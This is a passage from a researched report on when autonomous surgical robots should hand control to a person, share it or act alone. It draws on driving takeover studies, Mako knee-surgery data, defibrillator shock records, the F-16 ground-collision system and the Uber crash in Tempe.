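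The type of alert also affects response time. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the alert also vibrated. That half-second difference is small on a motorway, but the kidney robot's cutter would move 1 mm in that time.

In one study, drivers given five seconds' warning took over in 2.10 seconds on average, while drivers given seven seconds' warning took 2.89. But short warnings also tend to make takeovers worse, because drivers overreact or act before they understand the situation. A fast response can therefore be a sign that the warning was too short.

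After their first deliberate input, drivers also need time to brake or steer away from the hazard. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that different studies recommend with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, people took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than that. If the kidney robot's supervisor needed the whole 8.65 seconds, the robot could cut at only 0.7 mm per second, even with a 6 mm margin. This limit is probably too strict for a supervisor who only has to stop the tool, but it may not be strict enough for one who has to take hold of it and continue the cut.

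Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm and ignore it, so more warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long the driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same amount of warning.

### Drivers at a surgical console

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 licensed drivers sat at the console of a da Vinci surgical robot connected to a driving simulator. The researchers attached parts of a steering wheel to the hand controls and fitted sensors to the pedals. The console suited the experiment because users can see the screen only with their heads in the viewer, and a sensor detects whether they are looking.

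While the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, the participants kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded and the car gave up control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a vending machine, three seconds ahead of the car. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was walking safely along the pavement. Each kind of alarm occurred once with an oncoming car and once without. The participants knew they would be penalized for braking unnecessarily.

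Takeover time averaged 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs without one. It had no significant relationship with collisions. These times end at the first change in the controls, so a typical driver had two or three tenths of a second left to avoid the pedestrian.

Awareness of the situation seemed to matter more. After each run, participants answered questions about the scene, such as what had caused the emergency and whether another car was coming. Those who avoided a collision scored 3.9 on average, against 2.8 for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). When Levendovics and colleagues analysed each scenario separately, the link was significant in the last two. Awareness also improved with practice, while takeover time did not.

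This is weak evidence because the group was small and everyone faced the scenarios in the same order. Some questions also tested memory for details that hardly affect safety, such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. Still, the result is consistent with *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study in which drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes faster. Awareness did little to help predict when deliberate control began once the researchers had accounted for another measure of the driver's state. Reacting quickly and taking over well appear to be partly separate abilities.

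The false alarms may be the most useful part of the console experiment for surgery. Collisions were most common in the second scenario, when a false alarm coincided with an oncoming car. Most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests that drivers often caused the accident by swerving. After the two false alarms, 27% and 40% of participants failed to identify the automation as the cause of the emergency. A surgeon who responds to a false alarm by grabbing the tool and pulling could tear tissue, while stopping the tool loses a little time. The safest first response to an alarm is therefore usually to stop the tool and let the surgeon look before any change of control.

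### What surgery has measured

In 2022 Nagy and Haidegger found that researchers who automate parts of surgery rarely assess handovers. No later experiment appears to have timed a surgeon taking over a cut from an autonomous robot.

Some studies count interventions instead. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes in vivo trials of a robot that moves the surgeon's camera. A surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to adjust the view by hand, while one with five years' experience did so four times. Such counts measure how often a surgeon has to step in, but a hospital would also need to know how long each intervention takes. These trials also covered only one operation per surgeon, with a robot whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

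Emergency drills with surgeon-controlled robots do provide times. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cardiac arrests with six teams in real operating rooms. Each team was supposed to undock the robot, by removing its instruments and detaching its arms from the patient, before anyone pressed on the patient's chest. The teams received training after the first round, and the third round came unannounced three to five months later.

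| Average time | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking | 29.7 s | 33.0 s |
| Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 s | 31.8 s |

With practice, the teams saved time by starting to undock sooner and beginning compressions more promptly. In three third-round cases, they began compressions before the last arms were clear of the patient. The teams got better at noticing, deciding and coordinating, but undocking itself did not get faster. The slowest team in the first round needed 106 seconds, even though everyone had learned on entering the room that they were about to practise a resuscitation.

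A supervisor might stop an autonomous surgical robot in a second or two, but replacing it with human hands could take half a minute or more if the patient is bleeding and the robot is in the way. The robot's developers should therefore report both times.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 experts from ten countries how teams should remove a robot in an emergency. Only 54% worked in units with a formal protocol, although 67% had experienced at least one emergency undocking. All 40 who voted on the point agreed that, when there is time for an orderly removal, an arm that is controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way. An autonomous robot would need to follow the same rule, because releasing everything it was holding as soon as a surgeon asked for control could injure the patient.

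Training can also speed up the switch to open surgery. The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a series of 20 simulations in which the time needed fell by 55.2%. Slower runs tended to contain more errors, and most errors came from people not knowing the order of the tasks. These results are a good reason to rehearse takeovers before an autonomous robot is used on patients, but they don't show that surgeons would become better at spotting a wrong cut.

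### Supervising from a distance

A supervisor in another hospital sees everything late, and the command to stop takes time to travel back. The combined delay adds to takeover time:

v(max) = d / (t(person) + t(machine) + t(network))

With a total delay of half a second, the kidney robot's cutter would travel 1 mm before the supervisor's reaction time began. The delay would use up a sixth of the window at a distance of 6 mm and almost half of it at 2.2 mm.

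Delay also makes the tool harder to operate after a person takes over. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* reports a test in which operators performed a small task through a remotely controlled robot with various delays. By the third session, they needed about 64 seconds with a direct connection, 60 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 66 at 300, 82 at 500 and 107 at 700. Short delays therefore did little harm, while long ones slowed people considerably. The first attempt at 700 milliseconds took 157 seconds, so practice only partly made up for the delay. The exact times are less useful than the overall pattern, because only four people took part in the direct-connection test and the work dates from 2009.

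A remote supervisor could therefore be good at stopping a robot but poor at finishing the operation by hand. Someone at the bedside would need to be able to take over. If the connection failed, no stop command could reach the robot, so it would have to enter a safe hold by itself.

### Which driving results apply to surgery

Takeover times probably vary widely among surgeons as well. A hospital should set a robot's speed using the slow end of its own surgeons' times, measured until the tool is under control, not until somebody touches a button. Alerts that use more than one sense would probably help, although an operating room is already full of sounds.

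The number of seconds transfers much less well. A supervisor is supposed to be watching the tool, whereas the drivers at the da Vinci console were texting. The supervisor can also often stop a slow tool, while a driver may have to steer a fast car around an obstacle. An attentive surgeon could well respond to an error in plain view faster than the 2.7 seconds typical of drivers. The drivers Wang and Zhou recorded are a closer match because they were also supervising, but the recordings don't show when they first noticed trouble.

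The surgeon's job is also harder because the wrong duct can look exactly like the right one, whereas any driver recognises a pedestrian in the road. The driving experiments measure how long people take to respond to a danger they can recognise, not how long a surgeon would take to spot a convincing mistake. Slowing the tool down won't help if the surgeon watches the whole cut and sees nothing wrong.

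Experience may not make people step in sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot and intervened when they thought it had failed. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. Waiting is sensible when a robot can back away from a wall, but with a cutter it could use up the time left to intervene.

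Putting more information on the screen doesn't necessarily help people take over faster. Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, tested three displays on 18 young drivers. Drivers reacted more slowly with a detailed picture of the surrounding traffic than with markings laid over the real road, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

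A more promising idea is to adapt the machine to the supervisor's attention, as Liang and colleagues propose for cars. The da Vinci console can already detect whether the surgeon is looking into it, so an autonomous robot could slow down or enter a safe hold when the surgeon looks away. However, looking into the console doesn't show that the surgeon understands the scene. Keeping the surgeon's hand on the tool might help more, because the surgeon would not have to reach for the controls.

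## Shared control: person and robot moving the tool together

In shared control, a person and a robot act on the same tool at the same time. Software can average their commands, or the person can move the tool while the robot resists movement past the edge of a permitted area. Resistance is usually safer for an irreversible step, because averaging can produce a movement that matches neither command.

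### Blending two commands

Let h be the movement the person commands, r the movement the robot's software proposes, and w the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. The tool then makes the movement:

u = w r + (1 − w) h

With w at 0 the person has full control, and with w at 1 the robot does. When the two roughly agree, the weight hardly matters. Suppose the tool has to get past a blood vessel 5 mm wide. If the surgeon steers 4 mm to the left of the vessel's centre and the robot steers 6 mm to the left, every possible average is safe. If the robot steers 4 mm to the right instead, most averages are not:

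| Robot's weight w | Where the tool goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 mm left of centre | Clear |
| 0.25 | 2 mm left | Hits the vessel |
| 0.5 | Centre | Hits the vessel |
| 0.75 | 2 mm right | Hits the vessel |
| 1 | 4 mm right | Clear |

Both commands were safe, but their weighted average steers the tool into the vessel at any weight between about 0.19 and 0.81. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes this as a basic flaw of weighted averages when there is more than one good route. Trautman instead considers several possible routes for both the person and the robot and picks the combination that fits best. This avoids averaging the two commands, but it depends on a good model of what the person intends.

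Many systems give the robot more control during the task as it becomes more confident about the person's goal. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that users often lose authority when this happens. The robot may also identify the right goal but be bad at reaching it.

Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, therefore added an estimate of the robot's own ability. Their software generates four possible movements for the same instruction, and its confidence falls if these are far apart or jerky. The weight is:

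w = σ[5(αβ − 0.4) − δ]

Here α is the confidence about the person's goal, β is the confidence about the robot's ability, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty δ is 0 when the two commands point the same way and 1 when they are opposite.

If α and β are both 0.9, the robot's weight is 0.89 when the commands agree and 0.74 when they are opposite. With opposite commands of equal size, the tool would move in the robot's direction at about half speed while the person pulled against it. That may be acceptable for moving toy bricks, but a cutting tool should stop, because strong disagreement suggests that the person or the robot is wrong. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes another remedy, which raises the person's share when the commands differ greatly so that the person can break away from the robot's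 guidance.

Du and colleagues had 12 people move and stack small objects with a robot arm. Each method had 48 attempts, half of them with objects unlike those in the robot's training.

| Method | Success, all attempts | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 83% | 96% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 10% | 21% | 0% |
| Weight based on the person's goal | 44% | 62% | 25% |
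| Weight based on goal and ability | 92% | 100% | 83% |

The best method beat manual control by only four attempts out of 48, and everyone used manual control first, so practice may explain some of the gap. Manual movements were also smoother. Poorly chosen weights had a much larger effect, making people perform far worse than they did without help.

### Shared control compared with switching and autonomy

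Sharing control does not necessarily reduce the person's workload. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 20 people guiding a simulated robot through a forest. The robot could find its own way but could not detect pools of toxic waste. With shared control, the robot always drove and the user shifted its path to the left or right. With switching, the user pressed a button to take over steering.

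Average workload scores were 48.5 with sharing and 50.9 with switching. In the second experiment, participants also had to spot animals along the way, and the scores were 50.6 and 50.3. Exposure to the waste, completion time and the feeling of control did not differ significantly either, and the statistical analysis mostly favoured no real difference. In an earlier version, the robot went back to its own route as soon as the user stopped steering, which users described as "fighting against the robot". Surgeons might well react the same way to a tool that kept returning to a path they had rejected.

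Full autonomy can outperform both shared and manual control when conditions are predictable. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports three tasks with a two-armed robot, in which success and speed increased as the robot did more of the work. The tasks were calibrated in a laboratory, so the robot's surroundings matched its plan.

In surgery, most of the comparable research concerns robots that move the camera or a second tool. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of such assistants in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*. The studies often reported less work for the surgeon, and about 62% of the evaluations used phantoms (artificial models of the body). In one simulation, people controlled the grippers while an AI controlled the cautery, the tool that burns tissue. These mixed teams succeeded every time and had fewer collisions.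 People had found the cautery about twice as demanding as the grippers, so dividing the work by difficulty can give the machine the irreversible part. In another study, the robot held silicone tissue taut while the surgeon cut it, which removes some of the surgeon's work but leaves the cut to the surgeon.

### Motion boundaries

A virtual fixture is a software boundary on movement. A guidance fixture pulls the tool towards a planned path, and a forbidden-region fixture keeps it out of an area. In both cases the surgeon supplies the movement, so the tool does not travel along the path by itself.

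Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, tested guidance with 20 people and a simulated da Vinci arm. Participants moved a ring along a bent wire and tried not to touch it. The hand control pushed them back towards the correct path with a force proportional to their distance from it:

F = k d

An additional damping term prevented shaking. With k at 80 newtons per metre, the push was 0.4 newtons at 5 mm from the path and 1.2 newtons at 15 mm, the edge of the guidance zone. The maximum is about the weight of a 120-gram object, so a person could easily push through it.

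Guidance reduced the average number of contacts from 31.9 to 20.9 and the average time from 96 to 75 seconds. A more elaborate version, with a softer push near the wire and a stiffer one further away, did not significantly improve results. Participants tended to find the guided task less demanding, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had only a flat screen, so the guidance may have helped them more than it would help surgeons who can see depth.

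The guidance in this experiment always led to the right place. Varga and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inaccurate guidance can make performance worse, which is a serious concern when anatomy varies. They also cite evidence that guidance lets people do a task with less visual attention. That is useful if the surgeon gives the spare attention to the patient, but it could make a misplaced path harder to notice. Unlike the driving study at the da Vinci console, none of these experiments questioned people about the scene afterwards, so they provide little evidence about awareness.

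### Hand-guided bone-cutting robots

The Mako is the main clinical example of a motion boundary. The surgeon moves the saw, which is mounted on a robotic arm, whereas some other robots mill bone on their own. To register the bone, the surgeon maps its surface with a handheld probe, and the software matches the map to a CT scan, as *Surgical Technique for Complementing Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty in Middle-Aged Patients* explains. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* says the system warns the surgeon about the boundary with beeps, vibration and colour changes. If the saw reaches the boundary, the system interrupts cutting.

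The cuts are usually close to the plan. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracies of bone resection, implant position, and limb alignment*, followed 36 patients of one experienced surgeon. *Accuracy of the Imageless Mode of the ROSA Robotic System* reports that the average error was between 0.4 and 0.7 mm, depending on the cut. It also cites experienced surgeons whose cuts to the thigh bone, made with manual instruments and a calliper, averaged within 0.1 mm of the target.

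The comparison makes the manual method look more accurate than it was, because cuts that were too thick cancel out cuts that were too thin in its average. Judging by how widely the manual cuts varied, their typical error was probably 0.3 to 0.4 mm. That is still slightly smaller than the robot's error, though the figures come from separate studies with different patients.

The large RACER-Knee trial gives a better idea of what the robot adds for ordinary surgeons. In it, 33 surgeons treated 339 patients with either the Mako or conventional instruments, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that leg alignment differed from the plan by an average of 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° without it. A year later, patients in the two groups were about equally aware of their artificial joints,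 scoring 49.2 and 50.2. Pain and movement were also similar, and 16 patients in each group had serious adverse events. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

Vaishya suggests that carrying out an imperfect plan more precisely does not help the patient. This is plausible, since surgeons still disagree about the ideal alignment.

### When the registered anatomy is wrong

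The robot enforces its boundary using the registered model of the bone. If the model is shifted by 3 mm, the saw can cut 3 mm too deep in one place and stop 3 mm too early in another, without warning in either place.

Small mistakes can cause such a shift. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* warns surgeons not to press the probe hard into damaged cartilage. *Comparing the express and enhanced workflows for restoration of hip length* reports that the trackers that follow the bone's position can come loose in poor-quality bone. Surgeons can touch a fixed checkpoint in the bone again to detect whether a tracker has moved, but this will not reveal a registration that was wrong from the start.

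Good surface matching is not enough either. Kikkuri (2024), in *Conference Proceedings for the 10th Annual Meeting of Arthroplasty Society in Asia*, describes 84 patients whose bone surfaces matched their scans to within 0.2 mm. When the surgeon then marked anatomical landmarks by sight and touch, the resulting knee axis was wrong by up to 9.7°, an error of about 5 mm at a point 30 mm from the centre of rotation. A system that relies on such landmarks instead of a CT scan could build this error into its plan.

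Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, analysed 140 reports to the national regulator, 45 of which concerned the Mako. In nine of these, the saw cut 1.5 to 3 mm deeper than intended, even though the boundary was active. Six others described registration or set-up errors, such as scans assigned to the wrong side of the body. Nobody knows how many operations the reports came from, so they can't be used to calculate how often these problems occur.

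In one report about another robot, the ROSA, the system had validated a planned cut of 9.5 mm, but the surgical team measured it as 13 mm. A separate measurement of the removed bone can prevent the same error from affecting the next cut.

### Stopping and advancing

It seems safer to let a machine stop a tool than to let it advance one. When the surgeon moves the saw and the robot can only stop it, a cut beyond the boundary requires two failures. If the surgeon goes too far in 1% of cuts and the robot misses 10% of those, the rate of wrong cuts is 0.1%. If the robot makes the cuts instead, 1% of its proposals might be wrong. With a supervisor who accepts 60.6% of wrong proposals, as surgeons did in the gallbladder experiment, the rate is about 0.6%. The 1% and 10% are invented, and the 0.1% rate holds only if the surgeon's and robot's failures are independent. A bad registration can cause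 both failures by misleading the surgeon and misplacing the boundary.

A needless stop also tends to do less harm than a wrong cut. If p is the chance that continuing would cause harm L, and stopping prevents that harm at a cost of S, the machine should stop when:

p > S / L

If L is 1,000 units, as in the earlier examples, and a pause does 1 unit of harm, the machine should stop whenever continuing has more than a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Preventing one severed duct would justify hundreds of needless pauses. But if stopping does 100 units of harm, like abandoning a step in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 10%, and a machine that still stopped at 0.1% would injure patients.

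In two of the Mako reports, the arm locked inside the joint during cutting and locked again after a restart, so the team had to reset it and repeat the cut. Rowe and Rowe mention no resulting injury, and a saw stuck in bone may cause only delay. The same fault could be much more dangerous if the surgeon urgently needed to reach a bleeding artery behind the arm. A boundary that resisted the surgeon's hand could do similar harm if the artery lay outside the permitted region.

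A machine may also block a good command because it lacks information the person has. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, a robot waits behind a crowd in front of a lift. Its operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd will soon clear and tells the robot to go straight ahead. A collision guard rejects the command as unsafe, and the robot edges along the wall and gets caught between the crowd and the lift. Trautman also gives the opposite case, in which a startled driver jerks the wheel of a car that was driving safely and the guard correctly ignores the command.

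People may also come to rely on a machine's stops and warnings, so a surgeon who expects a warning may take its absence as approval. Rowe and Rowe found 11 reports that the software of a handheld bone-cutting system had failed to warn that a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone. Such a notch can lead to a fracture. In one case the surgeon made the cut and had to smooth the bone by hand.

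The argument for letting machines stop more freely is therefore strongest when the machine can only stop the tool from going further in. The surgeon should still be able to pull the tool back and to switch off the boundary with a deliberate action. A machine that can lock the tool in place or push the surgeon's hand has much more authority, and its developers should have to show that using that authority does not injure patients.

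### Safety layers with increasing authority

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, describe a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over supplies in a simulated operating room. It has three safety layers, each with more authority to intervene than the one before:

| Layer | What triggers it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The robot approaches a protected area around the surgeon | Slow the robot down, then stop it at the edge |
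| Handover | An AI model that watches the camera images detects a risk | Interrupt the handover and move the robot away, then let it resume |
| Emergency | Abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking | Override the other layers and stop the robot until a person resets it |

The emergency layer has the most authority but the simplest triggers. This is sensible because engineers can test a force limit more thoroughly than an AI model's interpretation of a scene. The emergency layer also reacted much faster, responding to abnormal force in about 20 milliseconds, while the camera-based layer took 4.8 seconds. A surgical cutter moving at 2 mm per second would travel almost 10 mm in 4.8 seconds.

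Jia and colleagues also tested hazards that the cameras could not see. The robot responded protectively in all five trials with the emergency layer on, but in only 40% with it off. Five trials are too few for a reliable estimate, because a perfect score is still consistent with a true success rate of about 57%.

The handover layer would need the most change for surgery. Backing away is a good response when the robot is holding gauze, but not when it is holding a clamp on an artery. The emergency stop would keep the clamp still, but the arm would then stay in place until somebody reset it, even if the surgeon needed the space.

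## When waiting for a person does more harm than acting

A rule that machines should pause before anything irreversible works only if they can pause safely. The gallbladder robot can return to its home position and relax the tissue while a surgeon thinks. When a heart has stopped pumping or a jet is diving towards the ground, there is no safe way to pause, and waiting itself does irreversible harm. In the ask-or-act rule, the harm from delay then outweighs any harm a person's check could prevent. This problem has already arisen outside the laboratory with defibrillators, fighter jets and self-driving cars, with very different results.

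| Situation | Time before severe harm | Harm if the machine acts wrongly | Harm if it waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart in a fatal rhythm | Minutes | A painful, unneeded shock | Death |
| Jet diving at the ground | Seconds | The pilot briefly loses control of the flight path | Loss of pilot and aircraft |
| Car about to hit a pedestrian | About a second | Needless hard braking, perhaps a collision from behind | A worse crash |
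| Car that has stopped after a crash | No deadline for moving | Injury to anyone under or beside the car | A blocked lane |

### External defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping. *Early Outcomes of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest after Early Defibrillation* (Terranova, Valli and colleagues, 2006) describes it as highly reversible with a quick shock but otherwise fatal within minutes, even if resuscitation starts immediately. Chest compressions can sustain the patient for a time, but they rarely restore a normal rhythm, and a shock becomes less likely to work the longer the fibrillation lasts. According to the review *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, survival depends most on how quickly the patient receives a shock.

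Most defibrillators have a shock button, but fully automatic ones deliver the shock without anyone pressing it. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* compared how people without medical training used the two kinds. Even with no instruction, 226 of 236 participants (95.8%) delivered a shock. That figure combines both kinds, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten failures were due to the button. A 15-minute lesson made participants significantly faster with both kinds.

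For most people, the shock button seems to be a small obstacle. It lets the bystander check that nobody is touching the patient, which the device cannot detect. The device judges the heart rhythm, because it does that better than the bystander. This is a good division of authority, but it works only because a person has to be there anyway to attach the pads. The large delay comes from waiting for someone to arrive with the device, and removing the button would not shorten that wait.

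### Defibrillators that act unless stopped, or always

Patients at high risk of cardiac arrest can wear a defibrillator all day. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it shocks them unless they press its response buttons. A patient who can press them is conscious and probably doesn't need an immediate shock. The lack of a response suggests that the patient is unconscious, so it is evidence in favour of acting. A surgeon's silence is much weaker evidence, since the surgeon may just be busy.

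*Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* covers 6,043 patients. The device restored a slower rhythm in 88 of them, 94% of those it treated for a dangerous rhythm, and it wrongly shocked 26 (0.4% of all patients). In 13 instances, the device misread the signal and the patient did not press the buttons that veto a shock.

An implanted defibrillator always acts without waiting for a person, because the patient may be unconscious, asleep or alone when their heart fails. It sometimes gives unnecessary shocks, mostly because it misreads harmless fast rhythms or electrical noise. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that 13% to 17% of patients in major trials of the early 2000s received such shocks. Across 16 trials published from 2002 to 2015, the average rate was 6.4% a year and falling. In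 a later study that combined better detection software with more careful settings, it was 1.9% a year.

The rate of wrong shocks still depends heavily on the patient and the design. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a study covering 14 years, 22% of patients received a wrong shock, and one cause was the normal rise in heart rate during exercise. For a newer implant with its wire outside the heart and blood vessels, *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* reports wrong shocks in 9.8% of patients within a year and 17.5% within three. The manufacturer then added software to filter out the most common cause, and a simulation on the recorded episodes suggested that it would cut wrong shocks by 29% without missing dangerous rhythms. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter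 Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, the rate with the new software was 7.1%, about 28% below the earlier one-year rate. The patients were different, so the close match with the simulation may be partly luck.

The doctors treating the children raised the heart rate that triggers treatment, eventually to 230–250 beats per minute, and required a fast rhythm to last longer before the devices responded. Wrong shocks fell quickly, and the devices detected life-threatening rhythms as well as before. A pause can therefore help even when nobody is available to ask, if the machine uses it to collect more evidence and the pause is short compared with the time available to act.

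Whether this record justifies acting alone depends on how harmful a wrong shock is. Wrong shocks cause serious psychological harm. Older studies also linked them to a 1.5-fold to twofold increase in deaths, but *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes a later analysis of five trials that found no such link. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, one patient in eight needed and received a shock over a typical follow-up of more than four years, and wrong shocks were about a fifth as common. On those figures, the device does more good than harm unless a wrong shock is at least five times as harmful as a needed one is beneficial. Some needed shocks treat rhythms that would have stopped by themselves, which narrows the margin, but it is still wide because the other rhythms would kill the patient within minutes.

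### How a fighter jet finds the last moment to act

A pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total period of incapacity at 28 seconds. *Point of Recovery* (Shapiro) describes a student pilot who blacked out in an F-16 and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, less than four seconds from the ground. An instructor was shouting "recover" over the radio, but a warning is little help to someone who cannot respond.

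The jet recovered by itself because it had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. According to Niedober (2014), the system finds the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map, projects its path forward and compares that path with a profile of the ground nearby. If a crash is imminent, it makes a last-second recovery by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

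Altunkaya and Ozkol give a precise definition of the right moment. The recovery should bring the aircraft down to a set safety height above the terrain and no lower:

min |h(aircraft) − h(terrain)| = h(buffer)

At least one control must also be at its permitted maximum until the aircraft passes its lowest point. Together, these conditions mean that the automatic recovery starts at the last moment it could still work, since any later the aircraft would hit the buffer or the ground. An alert pilot could have avoided the ground at any time before then, so intervening earlier would take away a decision the pilot could still make.

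A simplified calculation shows where that moment falls. The height needed to recover is roughly the buffer, plus the height lost while rolling upright, plus the height lost in the pull-up:

H = b + v t sin γ + (v² / 4g)(1 − cos γ)

In this formula, b is the buffer, v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive and t is the time needed to roll. It uses 4g because gravity cancels about one of the five g. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, with an invented buffer of 50 metres and one second to roll. It must start its recovery at about 50 + 177 + 467 = 694 metres, or 2,300 feet. Waiting one more second for the pilot to answer would lose another 177 metres, more than three times the buffer. Popular Science reports two rescues of unconscious pilots over Nevada in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Recovery must start higher in steeper or faster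 dives.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The system's developers ranked its requirements in that order, according to Shapiro. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a pilot spends nearly all of a flight without needing rescue, often deliberately flying low or close to other aircraft, and an unwanted pull-up could be dangerous. Altunkaya and Ozkol add that needless or early interventions disrupt the pilot's work and damage trust in the system. The pilot can also override the system.

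"Do no harm" requires more than caution about timing. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors, because a recovery based on wrong data might fly the aircraft into the ground. It does this even though the aircraft cannot safely pause and wait. That is reasonable because the pilot is usually awake and capable, so a system acting on wrong data is more likely to cause a crash than to prevent one. The balance of risks would be different if the system had detected that the pilot was unconscious.

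In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. It has since saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The company's *Auto GCAS* gives that total, as does the head of its Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The system has already exceeded a forecast, cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol, that it would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's whole remaining service life. Israel is now fitting it to its own F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two more aircraft types.

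A count of rescues leaves out needless recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent. The system's developers themselves estimate, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's website, that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 flies into the ground under control. The system's task is also unusually well suited to automation, because the terrain does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always safe.

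### Tempe: a second of waiting

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

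Uber's driving software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to take over even with an alert.

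The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Just before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Uber had not allowed it to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the software's upper limit, would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. However, Uber had also limited how abruptly braking could increase, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. Like Uber's software, Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, but it then uses full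 force.

Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This is strong evidence that a machine allowed to brake by itself could have saved her, although real sensors might have done worse.

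Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those rear-end collisions followed sudden braking. A rear-end collision is usually much less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. After the pedestrian crash, Uber let its software brake at maximum force to make a crash less severe, as well as to avoid one.

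The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Supervision could therefore have worked during the 5.6 seconds after the car first detected the woman, but it was a poor safeguard for the final 1.2 seconds.

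### San Francisco: moving too soon

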